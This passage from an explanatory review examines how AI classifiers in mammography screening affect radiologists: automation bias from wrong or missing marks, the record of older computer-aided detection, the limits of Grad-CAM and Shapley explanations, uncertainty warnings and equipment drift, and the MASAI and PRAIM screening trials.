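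Experience mattered even more in an experiment with 20 Turkish residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The residents read 15 invented cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was 33 to 80 percentage points off. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

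| Correct choice of what to do next | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Each percentage for malignant cases is based on 25 answers, so the advanced residents' apparent improvement with wrong estimates amounts to a difference of two answers. Early-stage residents seem to have partly noticed the errors, but they often followed the wrong estimates anyway. Their median confidence on a five-point scale was 3 for the wrong estimates and 4 for the suitable ones, compared with 1 and 5 for advanced residents.

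Fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted errors that misled NHS readers with 14 years' experience, probably because the residents' cases were in text. Each case described the lump or calcifications, and anyone who knew what the description implied could see that a low risk estimate contradicted it. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked on a mammogram, the reader has to find the cancer before they can notice the contradiction. Experience helps readers judge a mark that is there, as it did with the false aneurysms, but it may help much less when a mark is missing.

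### Thirty years of computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved an earlier generation of such software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

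Computer-aided detection had looked promising on test sets. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with CAD, up from 16.9%.

The gain didn't appear in American clinics. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) examined 1.6 million screening mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which had adopted CAD. At those 25, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

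Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 271 radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all 271 radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

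The last row is the most worrying, because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, but it is also the least certain. The radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others, so the women and the equipment could also have differed. Half of the 107 radiologists read at least 93% of their mammograms with CAD, which leaves few read without it for comparison. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

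They explain CAD's failure partly by its false marks. At best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who dismiss marks all day are likely to dismiss some correct ones. Unmarked cancers were a separate problem. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion without calcifications abnormal if CAD had not marked it. Later laboratory work, summarised in *The message matters*, similarly found that people miss a cancer more often when CAD fails to mark it than when they have no CAD.

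A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, however, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. Current classifiers also produce far fewer false marks than the old software. But readers may now check unmarked images less carefully, because they have more reason to trust a more accurate system.

### How many cancers get past both

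In St. Gallen, ProFound missed about 10% of the cancers imaged on Siemens and GE machines and 12 of 35 (34%) on Philips machines. If a hospital saw the same difference after changing its equipment, its classifier would go from missing 10 of every 100 cancers to missing 34. The table shows how many of those cancers the reader would also miss.

| Reader's sensitivity on the cancers the classifier misses | Missed by both before the change | Missed by both after the change |
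|---|---|---|
| 86% (independent errors) | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 71% (Nottingham, without AI) | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 39% (Nottingham, with AI) | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The calculation assumes a single reader who recalls every woman whose cancer the classifier marks. It also assumes that laboratory results carry over to screening and that the software, not the order of the two readings, caused the whole fall from 71% to 39%.

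It also assumes that the reader does equally well on the 10 cancers the classifier missed all along and the 24 it newly misses, which is doubtful. When the scores on a machine are too low, the classifier will also miss cancers that are easy to see, and the radiologists in St. Gallen, who read without the scores, had found all 12. If an unaided reader would find all 24, the total after the change stays at 2.9. Nobody seems to have measured how often a missing mark leads readers to overlook a conspicuous cancer. If it made them miss the same proportion as in Nottingham, about 45%, they would miss about 11 of the 24, for a total of 17.

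The change could also turn a helpful product into a harmful one. In the earlier estimate for the Dutch study, a reader's sensitivity rises by about 10 points on the cancers the classifier marks and falls by 32 on those it misses. Out of 100 cancers, a reader who uses the classifier would find five or six more than she would alone if it misses 10, but four or five fewer if it misses 34. She finds fewer with it than without it once it misses more than about 23% of the cancers. This threshold depends on two figures that come from different products and different readers, but it shows that a trial result from before an equipment change may not hold after it.

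### Changing when the reader sees the output

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises residents to form their own reading before they open the AI output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on the AI's answer. A hospital can enforce this order by having the software hide its marks until the reader has recorded an opinion.

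The closest test in mammography is the Romanian study, although it had no comparison group. The ten residents graded 223 breasts without help. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with their earlier grades and the output of a product called BreastView. They kept their first grade in 2,014 of 2,230 readings (90.3%). Of the 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the grade that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved further away.

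The residents used the output to lower grades as well as to find things they had overlooked. When BreastView reported no findings, they lowered 67 grades and raised 12. For about a third of all changed grades, they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. They were also much more likely to change grades they had been unsure of, changing 27.0% of those given with a confidence of 2 out of 5 and 3.6% of those given with a confidence of 5. A recorded first opinion may therefore give the least protection for subtle cancers, where it matters most, because readers probably feel unsure about them.

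Cîrlig and colleagues judged the grades against expert opinion, not biopsies, and had no group that reread the images unaided, so they can't say how many changes the software caused. Still, the grades improved modestly overall. The residents gave a grade of 4 or 5 to 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had graded that way, up from 72.0%, and false alarms did not increase.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray images in general, participants also committed to an answer before they saw a heatmap and the AI's decision. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. These losses are much smaller than the 32 points in Nottingham, but the tasks were too different to conclude that answering first explains the smaller losses.

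A stricter rule would let physicians use the output to add a recall but never to cancel one. The Aberdeen scheme described earlier worked this way, since physicians took a second look only at women whom double reading had not recalled. The drawbacks are extra reading and false alarms that a low score might have prevented. After seeing the output, the Romanian residents lowered 33 grades from 4 or 5 to below 4. If a grade of 4 or 5 had meant a recall, the rule would have blocked all 33 changes, including any correct ones. The rule also protects women only as long as readers make a real effort on the first reading. That effort could decline if readers come to expect the software to catch whatever they miss, and none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

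Where two people read each mammogram, a hospital could show the classifier's output to only one of them. If the reader who sees it finds 39% of the classifier's misses and the other finds 71%, both would miss 18% of them (61% × 29%), or about six of the 34 cancers in the example. This calculation again assumes that the readers' errors are independent, so the true number is probably higher. The physicians who settle disagreements would also have to avoid overruling the reader who didn't see the output merely because the classifier found nothing.

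Other proposals have less evidence to support them. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence in each output, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these. Telling radiologists how often the software errs might help, but *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that they took a system's false-alarm rate into account when it flagged a mammogram but not when it cleared one. For a cleared mammogram, how often the system misses cancers matters more, and the hospital may not know that rate after an equipment change. Gommers's group is testing whether to show the marks immediately or only on request.

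Lowering the threshold for marks would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but Lunit's threshold in Nottingham was already only 10 out of 100, and extra marks may slow readers down. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none, though some of that difference may arise because complicated images get more marks. The researchers still advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which requires a better classifier and not just a different threshold.

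Automation bias also weakens one of the warnings a hospital might use to detect drift. Pesapane recommends that radiologists record every disagreement with the software, which would include the cancers they find despite a low score. If readers find 71% of the classifier's misses, the equipment change in the example would raise the number of such finds from 7 to 24 per 100 cancers. If they find 39%, it would rise from 4 to 13. At a hospital with 60 cancers a year, the change would therefore add less than one disagreement every two months with the second group of readers, compared with nearly one a month with the first.

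## Do explanations help physicians judge the output?

Many developers add an explanation to a classifier's output to help physicians decide when to trust it. Image classifiers usually come with a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which regions most influenced the score. Classifiers that use measured features, like the Wisconsin measurements of cell nuclei, can come with a list of how much each feature raised or lowered the score.

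An explanation can misdescribe how the classifier reached its score, and even an accurate explanation may not improve the physician's decision. If a classifier mistakes a scar for a tumour, an accurate heat map will highlight the scar, and the physician may find the map convincing. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether it helps the physician.

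### How Grad-CAM builds a saliency map

Grad-CAM is among the most widely used saliency methods, according to Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*. It works on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. The last layer of filters produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a spiky edge, appears at each position. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

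1. For each feature map, calculate how much the cancer score would change if the value at each position rose slightly. The average over all positions is the map's weight.
2. At each position, multiply the value in each feature map by that map's weight and add up the results. Replace any negative total with zero.
3. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the mammogram and colour it.

The second step, as a formula, is:

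heat at a position = max(0, w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …)

Suppose one feature map detects spiky edges and has a weight of 0.5, and another detects smooth fat and has a weight of −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where their values are 1 and 5, the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, and the heat is zero because negative totals are set to zero.

The grid limits how much detail the map can show. Many standard networks shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels and end with a 7-by-7 grid. If the image is 21 cm high, each cell covers 3 cm, so the map cannot isolate a speck of calcium 0.3 mm wide.

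The colours can also mislead. Software often rescales each map so that its hottest point gets the brightest colour, so a healthy breast with a very low score can have as vivid a red spot as a breast with cancer. The map also cannot show why the classifier treated a region as harmless, because the second step discards negative totals. Pesapane, the Milan radiologist, tells residents that a saliency map shows which regions influenced the classifier but not why they did.

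### How Shapley values divide the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for a given patient and the model's average output. The software adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes across all possible orders.

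Suppose a model's average output is a 37% probability of cancer, the share of malignant samples in the Wisconsin data. For one patient, the output is 70% if the software uses only the area of her cell nuclei, 50% if it uses only their texture, and 90% if it uses both.

| Order | Change from area | Change from texture |
|---|---|---|
| Area first | +33 points | +20 points |
| Texture first | +40 points | +13 points |
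| Shapley value (average) | +36.5 points | +16.5 points |

The two Shapley values add up to 53 percentage points, the difference between 37% and 90%. The 30 Wisconsin features can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, so software uses mathematical shortcuts or only a sample of the orders.

### Why the credit for nuclear size is unstable

The radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus contain almost the same information. If a nucleus is perfectly round, any one of them is enough to calculate the other two. Real nuclei are less regular, but Li and colleagues still found strong correlations among several of the size and outline features.

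Suppose radius and perimeter are equal in every sample once converted to a common scale, and one patient is 2 units above average on both. The three models below give every patient the same score. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is usually calculated as its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

| Model | Credit to radius | Credit to perimeter | Total |
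|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × radius | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 × radius + 0.5 × perimeter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 × radius − 2 × perimeter | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Accuracy tests on these data cannot distinguish the three models, so a small change in the training data or settings may determine which one a developer gets. A physician using the third model would read that the patient's large perimeter counted as evidence against cancer.

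The credit also depends on what the software substitutes for a feature it has not yet added. If it substitutes the average, perimeter correctly gets no credit in the first model, which ignores it. But the software then scores nuclei with a large radius and an average perimeter, which could not exist. If it instead fills in the radius that normally goes with the known perimeter, either feature alone produces the full score of 2, so radius and perimeter each get a credit of 1, even though the model never uses perimeter.

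The total credit for size is 2 in every case, so it is safer to interpret the features as a group, as Li and colleagues recommend for their own results. They also found that a model with 20 of the 30 features had an AUC of 0.996, no lower than that of their best model with all 30, which suggests that the features contain much of the same information.

### Do saliency maps match the lesions?

Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, compared saliency maps with tumour outlines drawn by two radiologists. They ran four openly published classifiers on Finnish mammograms from 191 women with screen-detected cancer and 191 healthy women of the same age, imaged on the same type of machine. They used Grad-CAM to make a saliency map for each of the 370 images with an outlined lesion.

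The team measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × shared area ÷ (highlighted area + lesion area)

| Classifier | AUC reported by its developers | AUC in Finland | Median overlap with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 0.882 | 0.528 | 10.8% |
| GMIC | 0.930 | 0.571 | 29.1% |
| DMV-CNN | 0.886 | 0.571 | 38.0% |
| End2End | 0.950 | 0.688 | 4.2% |

These overlaps are best cases. A pixel counts as highlighted if its heatmap value is above a cut-off, and the team chose the cut-off that gave the greatest overlap with the radiologists' outline. A physician looking for an unknown tumour can't choose the cut-off this way because she has no outline.

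A map can highlight the right place and still have a low overlap if the highlighted area is much larger than the lesion. If a lesion of 1 cm² lies entirely inside a highlighted area of 10 cm², the overlap is only 18%. For the overlap to fall to End2End's 4.2%, the highlighted area would have to be about 47 cm². Pertuz and colleagues show that End2End's maps highlight large parts of the breast regardless of where the lesion is. Such a map may include the tumour, but it gives a physician little help in finding it.

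The team concludes that the more accurate systems use information from large regions of the image, not just from lesions. This assumes that Grad-CAM correctly shows which regions the networks used. End2End may have relied on the lesion while Grad-CAM highlighted too large an area. Replacing the lesion with normal-looking tissue and checking whether the score falls would help settle this. Four classifiers are also too few to establish a link between accuracy and overlap, and three of them had AUCs close to chance, so there was little successful detection to explain.

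Cancers that the classifiers missed could explain part of the poor overlap, since a map is unlikely to highlight a lesion that the network did not recognise. A more recent benchmark in the review by Pesapane and colleagues suggests that this effect is small. It measured how often the hottest point of a map fell inside a box that a radiologist had drawn around the lesion. This happened in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, and in 30% and 35% for two related methods. Counting only the cancers that the classifier had detected raised these figures by at most one percentage point.

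Methods designed for mammography do somewhat better. One reached 64% on the same kind of test, though on different images. Grad-CAM may have particular trouble with small findings. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM fell furthest behind human experts on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. Many breast calcifications are both small and complex in shape.

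None of the 14 mammography studies in the review measured how explanations affected the people reading the mammograms, which would be stronger evidence. Five only inspected the explanations for plausibility, seven measured them on data from the original source, and two tested them on outside data. The review's search found only 54 records from 11 years of publications, so it may have missed some studies.

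Plausible maps can give false confidence in a model. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* infers from heatmaps centred on masses and calcifications that its model relies on medical patterns rather than artefacts. But even when a heatmap highlights a mass, the network could also be raising the score because the whole image has the sharpness typical of a cancer hospital. In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, two radiologists, one of them a co-author, checked 100 maps and mostly agreed with the highlighted regions. Their agreement doesn't show that the network used those regions to reach its answer.

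### Six radiologists in Milan

The most encouraging evidence that heatmaps improve decisions comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists, two from each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. Each radiologist read all 200 alone, then with an AI system's suggested grade, then with the grade and a Grad-CAM heatmap, with at least a month between sessions.

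AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study in which researchers secretly changed 30% of the suggested grades by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, giving each reader 60 wrong suggestions. In half of these cases, readers saw the suggestion before deciding. In the other half, they gave their own reading first, and the researchers counted how often readers switched from a correct grade to the wrong one.

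| Wrong suggestions followed | Grade only | Grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reader saw the suggestion first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Reader gave her own reading first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heatmap sessions had about half as many errors of both kinds. On the examinations with unaltered suggestions, accuracy was 86.2% when the readers worked alone and 90.1% when they saw the grade and heatmap. This gain combines the effects of the grade and the heatmap.

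Giving an opinion before seeing the suggestion seems to have protected readers very little, although AuntMinnieEurope lists an initial unaided reading among the study's suggestions for safer practice. The two rows are not quite comparable, because the first may include wrong grades that readers would have given without the suggestion, while the second counts only correct readings that they changed.

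The least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions they saw first, and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%. With heatmaps, the rates fell to 20.0% and about 17%. Each pair had 60 such cases, so the gap without heatmaps was 25 errors against 18, which could easily be chance.

### What else could explain the improvement?

Every reader saw the heatmaps last. By then, she had read the same 200 examinations twice and worked with a system that gave wrong grades in 60 of them. After a month's break, readers may have forgotten individual images but could still have a growing distrust of the system. As in the Nottingham study, the fixed order mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of practice.

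With only six readers, one or two people can also shift the result considerably. The 180 readings in each cell of the table come from the same six people, so they are much weaker evidence about radiologists in general than readings from 180 different people would be.

The study's counts and its adjusted analysis both favour the heatmaps but differ on the size of the benefit. The counts for suggestions seen first give an odds ratio of 0.38, meaning that the odds of following a wrong grade were 62% lower with a heatmap. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71. This is closer to 1, although adjusting for differences between readers usually moves an odds ratio further from 1. The interval is also only about half as wide as expected from these 360 readings, so the statistical model may have included other readings.

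The most serious difficulty is that the researchers created the errors by changing the grade after the network had produced it. Grad-CAM calculates its map from the network itself, so unless they also altered the maps, each wrong grade came with a map from the original assessment. If the network recognised a highly suspicious mass and the researchers lowered its grade by one category, the map would still highlight the mass, and an attentive reader could notice that the grade did not fit.

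She would seldom get this cue from a real error, because when a network overlooks a mass, the grade and the map come from the same mistaken calculation and tend to agree. The Milan readers may have become better at spotting a mismatch that seldom occurs in practice. A fairer test would use the classifier's own errors, as the Nottingham study did, and show the maps that the classifier produced for them.

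### Experiments with less encouraging results

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of order in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* by randomly assigning radiologists to groups. Each of the 92 participants graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. They believed the suggested grades came from a real AI system, but the researchers had written them and made eight of the 30 wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of how much features such as shape, margin and age had supposedly contributed to each suggestion.

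The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. The experiment also included four groups who watched or skipped videos about the merits and faults of AI. Across all groups, radiologists chose the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

Participants opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, so lack of interest cannot explain the result for heatmaps. In about half of the readings, they looked at the heatmap before the suggestion. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. A hospital that buys a system with detailed feature explanations can't assume that busy physicians will read them.

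The experiment is weak evidence that heatmaps have no effect. If the seven groups were of similar size, each had about 13 radiologists, who together made about 100 decisions on wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, which made them less practised than most screening radiologists. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so this study, too, did not test the maps that a failing classifier would produce.

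Results from other kinds of imaging depend on who reads the images and what the comparison is. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations showing where to look significantly improved how internal and emergency physicians read chest X-rays, but helped radiologists only slightly.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, while their reading time fell by about a quarter. They too read the images without the maps first. The model was also unusually good at locating tumours. The hottest point on its maps was on the lesion in 91% of cases, so the radiologists saw few misleading maps.

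Heatmaps probably help least with missed cancers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends explainable AI to help radiologists use such systems in a more informed way. Yet its invented example of automation bias involves software that already uses heatmaps. The software highlights nothing on one mammogram, the radiologist quickly signs the report as negative, and a small tumour goes unnoticed. If the software displays maps only for suspicious findings, the radiologist has no explanation to examine when it misses a cancer.

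### Would an explanation reveal drift?

A saliency map can expose some shortcuts. If a network has learned to recognise the letters that mark left and right at the edge of an X-ray, the map may highlight those letters, and anyone can see that they are not breast tissue. A change in sharpness affects the whole image, so no single region of the map would stand out.

A software upgrade like the one in Grampian could change the scores but leave the heat maps highlighting the same tissue. If the software rescaled each map to its own hottest point, a cancer that scored 28 on a Philips machine in St. Gallen could have had as bright a map as one that scored 75 on a Siemens machine.

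In one study in the mammography review, the model's maps still highlighted the relevant parts of lesions at outside hospitals, even though its AUC fell on some tasks. A physician who checked only the maps would have had no reason to suspect that the classifications had become less reliable.

Shapley values have the same limitation. If a microscope makes every nucleus look too large, they attribute more of a high score to nuclear area. This describes the model's calculation correctly, but the physician cannot tell whether the patient's nuclei are large or only look large because of the microscope.

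The explanations may be more useful when averaged across many patients. A laboratory could chart the monthly average Shapley value for nuclear size, as a hospital can chart the share of women flagged. A sudden rise would be a reason to check the microscope. Charting nuclear size itself would be a simpler way to get the same warning, but the Shapley values would show whether the change was large enough to affect the scores.

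### Warnings about uncertain or unfamiliar cases

An uncertainty estimate is meant to show when a score is unreliable. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their scores. If five networks score a mammogram 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the scores consistently indicate that cancer is unlikely. If they score another 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, the scores differ widely, which the average of 0.38 doesn't show, and the software can warn the physician.

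But networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If new image processing smooths away calcifications, all five may give a cancer a score near 0.1, and their agreement will look like confidence. Xcyt's "suspicious" band, a simple uncertainty warning, failed in a similar way on the cancers Xcyt missed at Vanderbilt.

An out-of-distribution warning is based on how much a new case differs from the training data. The software can compare the numbers that the network computes from a new image with those from the training images, and flag the case if the distance exceeds a limit. This can work even when the score suggests high confidence.

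When a classifier uses measured features, the correlations that make Shapley values unstable help reveal faulty measurements. A large radius and an average perimeter may each be common, but together they would suggest an error. The enlarged microscope image would still escape notice in a single patient, because radius, perimeter and area all increase together, as they do in an ordinary sample with large nuclei.

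False warnings are another problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have breast implants and that the training data contained no women with implants. If a detector for unfamiliar images flags 90 of these women and 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 585 warnings, and about 15% of them are for women with implants. The classifier may also have scored many of those 90 correctly, since an unfamiliar image does not always lead to an error.

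A warning based on the image would miss some patients for whom the classifier's performance is unknown. A Native American woman's mammogram may look much like those in the training data, even if nobody has tested the classifier on enough cancers in Native American women. Very dense breasts hide more cancers, but they are common enough that a detector may not flag them as unusual.

These warnings are better suited to detecting changes in equipment. In the Newfoundland experiment, a simple model trained on labelled examples from each dataset correctly identified the source of almost every mammogram. A detector would have no examples from a newly installed machine, but differences that strong could still cause it to flag a large share of the new images. The hospital would then know that the images had changed, but not whether the classifier was missing more cancers.

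How the software presents a warning probably matters too. A low score may influence a physician even if a warning accompanies it, just as the Milan readers often gave up correct first readings. The software could instead withhold the score for an unfamiliar case and send the mammogram for reading without AI. With the detector in the example, this would apply to about 6% of women. Where the classifier had replaced the second reader, the hospital would need 585 extra human readings for every 10,000 women screened.

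## What have trials in working screening programmes found?

Trials in working screening programmes involve real patients and the errors the classifier makes in use. In the experiments on wrong suggestions and heatmaps, the readers' decisions affected no patients, and the researchers often chose how many errors the software made. In a trial, researchers can also count the cancers that appear after a normal result.

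### MASAI: one reader for most women

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19 of them. The four trial sites were Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*).

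In the AI group, Transpara 1.7.0 scored each mammogram before anyone read it. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious regions for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

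| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

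The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so the number of false alarms hardly differed. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Every woman in that group had at least one reading, leaving at most 8,205 further readings, so at least 84% of the women had only one reader. MASAI therefore largely compared single reading with AI against double reading without it. The trial tested the triage and the marks together, so their separate contributions cannot be determined from its results.

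### What the interval cancers establish

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with AI. It had a non-inferiority design, which meant the researchers had to show only that the rate was not more than 20% higher than in the standard group, a margin fixed in advance. The standard group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a true rate of up to 2.11 in the AI group would have been acceptable.

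The test depends on the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which puts the upper limit just below 1.20. The usual formula for such an interval reproduces the published limits. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.21.

The result makes an increase of more than 18%, or about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, unlikely, but it doesn't establish a decrease. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed 12% would arise by chance about 40% of the time (p = 0.41). Many accounts still treat the difference as an effect of the AI, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position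 paper from July 2026, correctly calls it non-significant. If AI does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of showing it.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as a description. Even for the aggressive subtypes, where the difference was largest, the confidence interval runs from about half as many cancers in the AI group to 8% more.

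#### Where did the extra cancers come from?

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 screen-detected and interval cancers and the standard group had 355. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Some women in the standard group probably have a cancer that a later screening will find. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group may also be ones that would never have caused symptoms. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

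The trial calculates sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so the extra cancers raise it whichever kind they are. Even with 93 interval cancers, the same number as the standard group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. About two-thirds of the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore doesn't depend on a fall in interval cancers.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because if the AI helped readers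 find cancers earlier, fewer should turn up among the same women next time.

Sensitivity was higher with AI at all ages and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), though these percentages are probably based on a few dozen cancers in each group.

### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use the AI

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms, with two radiologists reading each examination, as usual. Each radiologist chose, for every examination, whether to submit the report in an ordinary viewer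 or in one with AI. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of the two used the AI viewer.

The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the AI viewer displayed an alert and the suspicious region only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal. This happened in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

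#### How the choice biased the comparison

Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. That software had better tools for suspicious cases, such as zooming in on all four images at once. As a result, easy examinations accumulated in the AI group and cancers in the control group.

Across both groups in the study, radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged as normal and 14.2 per 1,000 of the others. If the AI had had no effect, radiologists would still have found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group, because the groups had different mixes of these examinations. The AI would have appeared to make radiologists worse at finding cancer.

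The team discovered the problem during the study and changed its analysis plan. It estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group from the examination's tag and the radiologists who read it. It then weighted each examination by its probability of being in the other group. For example, if a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 900 of 1,000 similar examinations, each of the 900 would get a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 a weight of 0.9, so both sets would count as 90 examinations.

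| Per 1,000 examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, only examinations not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, only examinations not tagged normal | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The increase in detection is fairly convincing. The adjusted increase is 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the AI group did better in all three comparisons, even though the mix of examinations put it at a disadvantage.

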